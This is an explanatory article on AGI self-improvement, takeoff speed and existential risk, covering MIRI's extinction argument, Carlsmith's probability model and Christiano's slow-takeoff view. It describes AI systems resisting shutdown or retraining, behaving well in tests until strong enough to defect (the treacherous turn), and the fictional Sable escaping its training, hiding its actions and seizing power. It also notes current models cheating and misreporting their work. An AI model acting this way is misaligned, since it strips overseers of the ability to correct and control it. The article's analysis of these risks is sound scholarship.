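# The dangers of the first human-level artificial general intelligence: how fast it could improve itself and how badly things could go

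## Human-level AI and the advantages of running on computers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. Several of the largest AI companies are trying to build one. Because AI research is intellectual work, an AGI could help design its successors, and some researchers think this could quickly take AI far beyond the human level. Informed people disagree widely about whether that would happen and what it would mean. Some expect human extinction, while others expect great gains in health and wealth that delay would only postpone.

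A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans, or than large human organisations, at almost all intellectual work. The transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades. The mechanism usually proposed for a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. If this loop compresses years of AI progress into months or less, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

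### Where the idea comes from

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that once machines could think at all, they would probably soon outdo people. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the argument its current form in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good therefore called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

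Good added a condition that many later quotations drop, which is that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it would probably arrive in the twentieth century, but it did not. His reasoning also fails to show that each improvement would take less time than the one before. A machine that designs better than people do will produce a better machine, but if every improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could become very slow.

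Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, estimated how long the process would take. He began with a machine that matches one person at solving problems in several fields, including computer science. Building ten thousand duplicates, enough to equal the world's computer scientists, would take about ten years, and the duplicates would then speed up progress in computing itself. On one set of assumptions, his equations reached infinity about eleven years later. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and instead estimated growth of at least a hundredfold. He compared the effect to a single year that brought relativity, the car, the aeroplane, the fusion bomb, the laser and the digital computer.

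In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993) forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He was blunter than Good about the consequences and named physical extinction as one possibility. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) later brought these ideas together. In a review, Brundage (2015) judged the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature.

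### What "human-level" means

Definitions of AGI and superintelligence vary. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. Bostrom's late-1990s essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* set a lower bar, requiring an intellect that far outdoes even the ablest individuals at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. A system could meet Bostrom's definition and still do worse than a whole research field working together.

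AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so "human-level" does not mark a single point on a scale from child to average adult to professor. A system counts as AGI only when its weak abilities have caught up with people's, and by then its strong ones will have been superhuman for some time. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already exceed people in many respects. The human standard also moves, because people can do more with better tools and education.

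Not every AGI could start an intelligence explosion. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) point out in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that a machine clever enough to run a household might be useless in an AI laboratory. If all AGIs were like that, human thinking would still set the pace of research, and growth would go on as usual. They therefore use "first AGI" to mean one that understands its own design and can do the work of a good AI researcher.

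AI may well reach the two thresholds in the opposite order from the one this example suggests. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, think that companies may automate AI research before most other work (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). AI research is mainly digital and offers many clear measures of success, the companies have unmatched data on it, and whoever automates it gains an edge over competitors. A system could then be an excellent AI researcher while still failing at much of what an ordinary office worker does, and it could start improving itself before anyone agreed that AGI had arrived.

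The systems of late 2026 fit this uneven picture. The most capable are large language models, which companies run as agents that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, the best of them complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, while the systems of 2023 managed tasks that take people a few seconds. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026 it completed 26% of the company's research and development work under only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. AI systems have proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. They have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system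 that would let an ordinary user gain more control over a machine than they are allowed. Yet they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days.

### What a computer allows that a brain does not

A trained AI system is a very large file of numbers and a program that uses them. People know how to store, copy, move, halt and alter files, but they can do none of this to a brain. Most of the advantages of digital minds come from this difference, and most of them grow with compute, the hardware and processing used to train and run AI systems.

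Speed is the most obvious advantage of running on computers. Language models can already read several books in seconds, and more compute can speed up their reasoning, either by shortening each step or by running many lines of thought in parallel. Good expected the pulse rate of computers to be about a million times that of the brain. How much a machine could achieve through speed alone is less certain. Loosemore and Goertzel imagine a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person and goes from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. But a day at that speed amounts to less than three years of thought, so the machine would also have to be a gifted student. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that only runs faster, and "strong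 superhumanity" for one that thinks better. Even the weak form worried him, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his guards would have years, by his own clock, to find helpful advice that would get him released.

Copying probably matters more than speed. Every new surgeon takes decades to train. As Solomonoff noted, the first very intelligent machine may be expensive to train, but training the next costs very little because its owners can transfer the contents of memory from one machine to another. The copy is exact and can include everything an individual system has learned on the job. A developer could therefore take one agent that has spent a week getting to know a problem and turn it into a thousand agents that know it equally well.

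Copies can also pool what they learn afterwards. People pass on experience through speech and writing, which lose most of it, but developers can store the complete record of what one AI system saw and did and train others on it. If the copies are alike, developers can also combine the small numerical corrections that experience makes to each one. However, Genewein and colleagues note that a record of someone else's actions does not always contain what a learner needs to make good decisions of its own.

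An AI system does not tire, and one person can direct many at once. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day across parallel agents.

Developers can also edit and test a digital mind in ways that would be impossible or wrong with a person. They can save a copy, change something, run both versions on the same thousand problems and keep the better one. They can pause a system halfway through a thought and restore it later. A system that improves AI systems can experiment on copies of itself without risk to the original. These abilities also help people who want to keep such systems safe, but developers can see every number in a model without understanding how it works, and Chan and colleagues report that recent generations have become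 harder to oversee.

Finally, an AI workforce grows when its owners buy more hardware or find more efficient software. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, that spending on hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these multiply effective compute by roughly 11 a year, which they round down to ten. Ten more years at that rate would multiply the total by ten billion, enough to run more than eight billion AI systems, about the current human population, for each one that runs today. Genewein and colleagues do not predict this, because each factor is uncertain and investment may not keep growing so fast. Even without growth in investment, they expect the compute cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year, so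 that a job costing a billion dollars now would cost just under a thousand in ten years. More advanced systems may need much more compute each, which would offset part of the gain.

Digital minds are free of the limits of biology, but not of all physical constraints. A skull does not limit their size, they need neither sleep nor childhood, and they can outlast the machine they run on, because the same program runs on any computer that is powerful enough. They still depend on chips, electricity, cooling and buildings. Brains may even have an advantage in energy use, since analogue computation could in principle need less. Improved software can be put to work almost at once, but Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware usually requires manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Electricity could also be a limit. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*,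 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that AI would need significant power to do work equal to half of the world's labour, with the amount depending on how much text the systems must generate for each unit of useful work.

This dependence affects how sudden a takeoff would be. Loosemore and Goertzel think that if the first AGI needed an exotic supercomputer, the world could build perhaps hundreds more with a massive effort, but not a million in a couple of years, and the machine might take five years to double its intelligence. Governments and companies would then have time to adapt. If the AGI ran on ordinary hardware with openly available software, the doubling might take two months, which would leave them very little time.

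### How many researchers one company could run

Chan and colleagues have estimated the size of the workforce that copying would make possible. Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that are on average a little shorter than a word. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. To convert tokens into labour, the estimate uses a set of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. The division is then simple:

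10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is equivalent to twenty million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way in the number of tokens per researcher-day gives a range of two million to two hundred million. Frontier AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate follows a method from the research organisation Epoch AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about seven million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. It put OpenAI's output at around 19 trillion tokens a day and converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours, or about 240,000 tokens per working day, which gives 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens that GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length,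 and gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. An older approach, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. The result depends heavily on the method of conversion, but even the lowest of these figures is many times the number of people now doing the work.

The calculation by Chan and colleagues assumes that AI systems with the skill of an expert researcher will cost no more to run than today's systems, which do not yet have that skill. This could easily be wrong, but the conclusion holds even if the cost is much higher. If expert-level systems cost a hundred times as much to run, the estimate falls from twenty million to two hundred thousand. The cost would have to rise about two-thousandfold to bring the estimate down to ten thousand, which is roughly Epoch AI's count of everyone employed at the leading AI companies. The calculation also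 assumes that all of OpenAI's capacity for running models goes to research, though in practice customers use much of it.

It is harder to estimate how much research twenty million such researchers would get done. Epoch AI stresses that its figure does not mean that OpenAI could fill seven million jobs, because present systems cannot do some tasks at any price. Research also does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. People duplicate one another's work, some problems cannot be solved until others are, and, as Chan and colleagues remark, a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Solomonoff, by contrast, thought that a machine with many times one person's capacity would be more productive than that many separate people, because its parts could share everything, including ideas that scientists struggle to explain to one another in words.

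Actual use in 2026 is far more modest. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday means that agents run for a combined 24.8 hours for every eight hours a researcher works. The figure measures running time, not research done, and people still choose the priorities, judge the results and step in when a task goes wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents. In the same account of its research, the company acknowledged that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

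### Two grades of catastrophe and four views

Discussions of the danger often fail to distinguish two kinds of disaster. A global catastrophe does worldwide harm from which civilisation could still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. If someone used AI to design a virus that killed a tenth of the world's population, it would be among the worst events in history, but the survivors could rebuild and change how they handle the technology. Nobody could do so after an existential catastrophe, which is why many people give it a weight out of proportion to the number of deaths. It need not involve any deaths. If AI systems permanently took over every important decision and people had no real say over their future, most of humanity's potential might still be lost. Chan and colleagues name both the marginalisation and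 the extinction of humanity as extreme results of losing control of AI systems, which means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut them down.

People hold four broad views of the danger. Some think a rapid takeoff would probably end humanity, while others think the danger is serious but could be reduced through technical work and policy. Sceptics of the intelligence explosion expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, and optimists think a good outcome is likely and delay would be harmful. These groups disagree about whether automated AI research would keep accelerating or run into obstacles, whether advanced systems would pursue aims their makers did not intend, whether superior intelligence would bring power over the physical world, and how much risk the benefits could justify.

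## The view that a rapid takeoff would probably end humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, hold the most pessimistic of these four views. Their thesis, which *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* quotes in full, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They think a safe superintelligence is possible in principle, but that people are nowhere near knowing how to build one.

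Yudkowsky originally wanted to build a superintelligence himself, and founded the institute in 2000, under another name, to do so, according to Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025). In 2008 he set out the danger in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the case its academic form. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a version for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It was on the New York Times bestseller list within three weeks, according to Kris Yotam's wiki.

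The argument has five main premises:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis).
2. Almost any goal makes survival, resources and freedom from interference useful (instrumental convergence).
3. Training selects for behaviour and leaves a system's inner aims unknown.
4. A system with unwanted aims may behave well until it is strong enough not to need to (the treacherous turn).
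5. A fast takeoff leaves one attempt, with no chance to learn from failure.

It also assumes that a superintelligence could defeat humanity if it tried, which is a separate dispute about how far intelligence brings physical power.

### Intelligence without good aims

The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. This is Bostrom's 2012 wording, as quoted in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*. The thesis contradicts the common expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that turning the world into paperclips is pointless.

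Yudkowsky and Soares defend the thesis in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book, by imagining a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person would work out how to make cubes efficiently and would not stop after noticing that cubes are dull. So a mind can contain all the reasoning needed to make cubes, and another mind could have the same reasoning connected directly to its actions, without a family to feed. This second mind might pass any written ethics exam and still choose whatever action produced the most cubes.

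The 2008 chapter explains why this seems so unnatural. If a complex biological trait needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten. Natural selection can therefore build complex traits only from genes that nearly everyone already has, so all people share the same basic emotional machinery. Because they never meet a mind without it, they mistake it for part of intelligence.

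The thesis is only a claim about what is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states that possible designs include both AI systems that make paperclips and ones that are nice, and that the thesis does not settle which kind people will build. It matters to the argument because it denies that great intelligence must bring good aims. If intelligence did bring good aims, a superintelligence would correct its own faults and the other four premises would hardly matter.

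*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people who worry about AI establish this modest claim but then rely on a much stronger one, that intelligence and motives will in practice be almost unrelated. The objection is fair against careless uses of the thesis but weaker against the 2025 book, because Yudkowsky and Soares grant that any method of producing AI makes some preferences easier to instil than others. They expect bad aims because of how training works.

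### Why indifference is enough

Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that pursue goals, so the argument must first show that a superintelligence would pursue them. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its own case, calls a system goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish, for example, always plays to win, and when an opponent blocks its plan it finds another. Companies want agents that can finish long, complicated projects. Such projects keep going wrong, so an agent that reliably finishes them must be good at getting around obstacles.

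People can also be obstacles, because they could switch a system off or replace its goal, and either would stop it from achieving the original goal. More money, computing power and control over events would help with nearly any project. Bostrom's list of such generally useful aims also includes better technology and greater intelligence. A system could pursue all of these aims without any instinct for self-preservation, because they would help it complete its task.

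Instrumental convergence makes a strange goal dangerous. Without it, a machine whose only goal was titanium cubes might stop at one quarry, and the risk would depend on which goal the machine had. Philosophers dispute how far instrumental convergence holds, and experiments on present systems are also relevant. If it holds, Yudkowsky and Soares can predict conflict without specifying the machine's goal.

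The arguments for this view also do not depend on the machine hating anyone. MIRI expects a superintelligence to treat people much as builders treat the crabgrass on a site they are clearing. Yudkowsky's best-known line is that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are simply "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People need air, water, food, sunlight and a narrow range of temperatures, all of which depend on matter and energy that a machine could put to other uses. Even if it took no interest in people, its factories could multiply so fast that their waste heat made the planet uninhabitable within months. It would also have a reason to remove people deliberately, since they could build a second superintelligence with different goals.

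Trade might not protect people from a superintelligence. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a party that is better at everything still gains by trading with a weaker one, because each can specialise in what it gives up least to produce. But the law assumes that the stronger party cannot take what it wants. MIRI gives the example of horses, which people stopped keeping for work once they had cars. A superintelligence could likewise use the land and energy that support a human worker to run more copies of itself.

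A stronger objection is that even slight concern for people would save them. A machine with the resources of a solar system could leave the Earth alone with almost no effect on its other projects. The argument for extinction therefore depends on the machine having essentially no concern for people, which is a stronger claim than that its aims would be imperfect. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and in *Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of the supplement, they call it unlikely that AI would care about people even a small amount. They imagine birds who feel strongly that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. Rich aliens could easily arrange their own nests this way, but they would not, because they do not care about it even as a low priority. The story shows that such a mind is possible, but not whether training on human writing would produce one.

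### What good behaviour proves

Engineers create a modern AI system by writing a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well. They do not specify the system's aims directly, and they cannot interpret the numbers well enough to tell what those aims are. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system. It regards the inner problem as more basic because developers cannot yet make a system pursue the goal they choose.

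Evolution is MIRI's main example of how this goes wrong. Natural selection had one simple criterion, the spread of an organism's genes, and it produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes led to good nutrition until people learned to make junk food. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might end up with aims that match helpfulness in training but differ from it when the system is more capable or has new options. MIRI acknowledges that deep learning is much less random than evolution, but argues that the comparison still holds because both find simple solutions that work and then build on them.

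The premise that developers cannot inspect a system's aims makes the danger expected rather than merely possible. If developers could inspect those aims, they could discard the bad systems and keep the good ones. They would still have to choose a goal wisely, and somebody might choose a bad one on purpose, but they would know what they were releasing. The premise alone does not establish MIRI's conclusion, because it shows only that the aims are unknown. The further claim that they will probably be lethal rests on the comparison with evolution and on MIRI's view that most possible goals leave no room for people. But training does not pick goals at random, so the share of possible goals that are lethal is a poor guide to the share of trained systems that would be lethal.

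Testing could fail to reveal a system's unwanted aims, mainly because of what Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". A weak system with such aims does best by cooperating, since its makers would otherwise retrain or delete it. Once it is too strong for them to do so, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. A system with bad aims that understands its situation would therefore be expected to behave as well in tests as one with good aims. Bostrom imagined smarter systems causing fewer accidents for years, so that everyone reasonably concludes that smarter means safer. The pattern would end when a system became strong enough to gain by no longer cooperating.

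This kind of turn can happen without deceit. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* describes a "King Lear problem", after the king who judged his daughters by how they behaved before he gave up his power. An AI system might really behave well while people are in charge and differently once they are not, and nobody can run a clean test in advance of how it would behave after people lose control.

If misaligned systems always showed signs of misalignment while they were weak, developers could act on those signs. Catastrophe would then happen only if people ignored the signs or hid them, perhaps because a competitor was close behind. MIRI thinks this could also happen. It adds that a system trained not to show dangerous reasoning may continue that reasoning where developers cannot see it.

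### Only one attempt

Engineers usually make new technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot use this method for an AI that could kill everyone. They must align the system before it gains that ability, and the alignment must still hold afterwards. However much they test beforehand, they are not testing under the conditions in which they will depend on the result.

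They compare this to making a colleague, Bob, the dictator of a country. A trial run as mock dictator of his town would not reveal much, because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. Developers could try to fool an AI system into thinking it has a chance to seize power, but that would test only a system weak enough to fool. They could set several superintelligences to police one another, but that arrangement would also have to work the first time. A scientific theory that succeeds in familiar conditions can still fail in new ones. Newton's physics gave very accurate predictions for centuries, yet a navigator who relied on it for a voyage near the speed of light would miss the target. Before Einstein, the only signs of a problem were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

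A fast takeoff would make all this worse, because developers would have almost no time with systems just below the dangerous level. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter compares a sudden acceleration in progress to a chain reaction in a nuclear pile. The reaction dies away if each splitting atom causes slightly less than one further split on average, and grows exponentially if it causes slightly more than one. Self-improvement might have a similar threshold, in which case the pace of human research would be a poor guide to the pace beyond it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side of the debate state what returns it expects when intelligence is reinvested in producing more intelligence, so that history could prove it wrong. His own evidence included the growth of our ancestors' brains, which he took as a sign that extra brain tissue became more valuable as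 the brain's organisation improved.

MIRI also expects a superintelligence to move quickly once it exists. As a lower limit, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, doing about two hundred years of thinking in a week. MIRI concedes that experiments would not speed up as much, but expects fast thinkers to need fewer of them. It concludes that a superintelligence would soon have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to overpower all other actors.

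The fifth premise combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that a failure beyond a certain level of capability would be final, which could be true even if AI took decades to reach that level. The second is that people would have little relevant experience by then, which is much more plausible if the takeoff is fast. Much of the debate about the 2025 book has been about whether the first claim is enough without the second.

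### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book tells one extinction story. A company called Galvanic has just trained an AI model named Sable, which reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read. Galvanic has discovered that Sable performs better when more copies of it think in parallel, and its engineers set the model to work overnight for sixteen hours on a large set of mathematical problems. During the run, Sable concludes that it would do better with new skills and more resources, and it finds a way around the training meant to keep it from escaping. It escapes, acquires money, computers and human helpers, and conceals what it is doing. Eventually it designs a virus that causes a pandemic in several waves. As people die, the survivors rely more and more on AI for medicine and labour. Sable makes itself vastly more intelligent only after it controls the planet, and the remaining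 people then die as it puts the Earth to other uses.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Each step may be plausible, but a story with many steps is very unlikely to come true exactly as told. The company, the virus and the order of events are illustrations. They predict only the ending, which they consider easier to foresee than the route because many routes lead to it. A beginner playing the chess program Stockfish can likewise be sure of losing without knowing which move will decide the game. But that confidence comes from a great many finished games, and no such record exists for superintelligence.

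The story has no intelligence explosion until people have already lost. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms of MIRI explains that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their argument works without one. The takeover also doesn't involve molecular machines, which feature in Yudkowsky's older writing.

### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

Collier thinks the book's argument depends on a fast takeoff. Writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, she argues that its certainty makes sense only if the first superintelligence is so unlike earlier systems that studying them is no help. If progress is continuous, even if it is fast, she expects people to have more than one try. She points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, whereas real systems have spent years in that range. She also objects that he reached the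 same conclusions in the 2000s, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and that learning from human text might well give a system more human motives. In reply to an earlier version of her review, Yudkowsky said that his case does not depend on a fast takeoff.

Harms defends that reply by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. People may have relevant spacecraft and years of experience, but they still get only one chance to deflect it, because a miss would kill everyone. He thinks work on weaker systems is useful practice, but at an easier task. He answers her point about hand-written AI by saying that the old argument never depended only on aims changing during self-improvement, since nobody knew how to write down the right aims in the first place.

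The asteroid comparison shows that there could be only one attempt even without a fast takeoff. Collier's main reply, in the comments below Harms's essay, is that it does not show the attempt will fail. She would accept that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but she does not think the book shows, as promised, that nothing anyone now plans can work. She adds that taking over the world is hard and may require slow laboratory experiments, however intelligent the planner is. There could be a long period in which AI outperforms human experts but still could not defeat humanity.

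They also disagree about Sable. Collier sees a model that suddenly gains the desire and ability to escape in one night as exactly the kind of leap the authors claim not to need. Her critics answered that Sable has the same general abilities as its predecessors, only stronger, and that earlier versions may have had the same thoughts without being able to act on them. Collier replied that the developers should then have learned something from those versions that would help them contain this one. This seems right, and it means that a slow takeoff could considerably improve the odds of the final attempt, even though there would still be only one.

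*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticizes the book for assuming a sharp line between ordinary AI and superintelligence. It compares AI gaining power gradually to a politician who becomes a mayor, then a governor, and only much later the ruler of a country, so that people can see how he uses real power at each stage. Defenders of the book reply that the last promotion would still be the first one nobody could undo, and that a misaligned system would have no reason to misbehave earlier if it expected to be caught.

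Other reviewers doubted the quality of the evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticized the book for offering parables and analogies where readers would expect proof. Lawfare judged the thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before the first superhuman system arrives. The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended the book to general readers, though Collier notes that they are much less certain than its authors. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read.

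### A worldwide halt

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. MIRI therefore wants an international ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control of the hardware, until scientists agree that it can be done safely. That could take several generations of researchers. One cautious company stopping alone would not be enough, because others would continue. A democracy winning the race would not help either, because on this view whoever builds a superintelligence will not control it.

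As a first step, MIRI proposes an "off switch" for frontier AI. Governments would track the relevant chips, restrict advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who could order a shutdown and how. MIRI hopes that people who reject a ban will still support the off switch, because it would also help with lesser accidents. Under the book's proposal, no one could own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and states might have to disable data centres that broke the rules.

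Collier reports that mainstream safety organisations consider such limits impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy. Harms answers that eight of these chips cost over $200,000 and are built for data centres, so few people would notice the restriction. Existing AI tools could keep running, and medical AI could continue under supervision. He argues that the world would give up future gains but would not become poorer than it is now.

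The philosopher William MacAskill also thinks AI takeover is a serious risk and wants governments to have the option of slowing AI down, but he objects to treating a halt as the only measure that matters. MIRI's defenders say that present safety work is insufficient, not that it is useless. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure even of that, when the work could include help from near-human AI and keeping such systems under control could give researchers more time. One commenter asks in return why anyone should be confident that the work will be enough. The lack of proof that safety work will succeed is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the work will almost certainly fail. MacAskill also worries about the practical effects of the message that only a halt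 matters. He once tried to persuade a wealthy donor who took the risk of AI takeover seriously to fund safety research, but failed because the donor thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development and considered that hopeless.

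## The view that the danger is serious but can be reduced

Many researchers accept most of MIRI's premises but reject its conclusion. They think an intelligence explosion is possible and could end in human extinction. However, they expect the outcome to depend on how developers build AI and what governments require of them. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped found modern machine learning, hold this view. So do the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

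Carlsmith (2026) says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety depends on three abilities: making each new level of capability safe, judging how risky the next step is, and holding development back when safety requires it. MIRI relies almost entirely on holding development back, because it does not expect safety research to succeed in time. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has concentrated on safety research.

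### Carlsmith's six premises

In an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith broke the risk of a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do. They need not be superintelligent, and the argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

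| Premise, assuming that all the earlier ones are true | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
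| 5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise was a forecast about timing, and it now looks low given what AI agents can already do. People have an incentive to build such systems because they are useful for long projects, as MIRI also argues, though Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that this incentive would turn out weaker. Bengio's organisation LawZero is trying to develop an alternative, an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own.

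Carlsmith shared MIRI's concerns about alignment training and the usefulness of power, but he thought developers might avoid the problem by limiting what a system can do, how far ahead it plans or where it operates. Even if they fail, someone would still have to deploy the unsafe system. Developers who notice the problem could hold back, but a competitor might not, and developers may not notice it if the system behaves well in tests.

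MIRI's argument about having only one attempt bears most directly on the fifth premise. Carlsmith gives this premise 40%, so he thinks people would more likely than not contain the trouble, even after failures costing a trillion dollars. That is reasonable if failures start small enough for people to shut systems down, retrain them and use other AI systems against them. If people cannot recover from the first serious failure, the figure should be close to 100%. The final premise leaves a 5% chance that the future still turns out well if humanity loses its power.

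Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make almost any conclusion look improbable. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and six at 80% give 26%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People avoid stating probabilities near 100%, and they tend to judge each premise by today's conditions instead of assuming that the earlier premises have come true. For example, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety work has gone badly, so total failure is more likely than it seems today. A list of premises also leaves out other ways the same outcome could happen.

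Carlsmith acknowledged this problem. He stated his probabilities as conditional on the earlier premises, compared the total with that of a shorter version of the argument that had fewer numbers to multiply, and warned readers not to take the precise figures too seriously. These steps weaken the objection but don't eliminate it, because he chose the numbers for both versions and may have made them agree without meaning to. The total is also sensitive to new evidence. If the first two premises become certain and the others keep their values, the product is almost 10%, nearly double the original. Carlsmith later raised his total above 10%.

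### A takeoff that leaves time to learn

How likely people are to contain early failures depends partly on how abruptly AI improves. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that takeoff would be slower and more continuous than Yudkowsky expected. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, output takes more than twenty years to double, so even his slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

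His main argument is that a slightly worse version of any powerful technology usually comes first. Many companies are trying to build useful AI, so somebody will find it worthwhile to build a system that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone can build one that is excellent at it. The mediocre system would already be very valuable. By the time a superintelligence arrived, weaker but still powerful AI systems would have transformed the economy.

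The usual counterexample is human evolution. Human brains are not very different from those of chimpanzees, yet people built a technological civilisation and chimpanzees did not. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, so large gains remained available when that ability started to matter. AI developers try to make each generation of systems as useful as possible, so they should leave fewer easy gains for one system to make all at once.

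A slow takeoff would help because people could study dangerous behaviour in systems too weak to do lasting harm. Customers would demand reliable products, governments would have reasons to act, and weaker AI systems could help oversee stronger ones. Christiano still thought people could lose control. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described a society that gradually hands its decisions to AI systems that are good at producing measurable results. Each step looks sensible, but the measurements reflect what people want less and less, and eventually nobody can take the decisions back.

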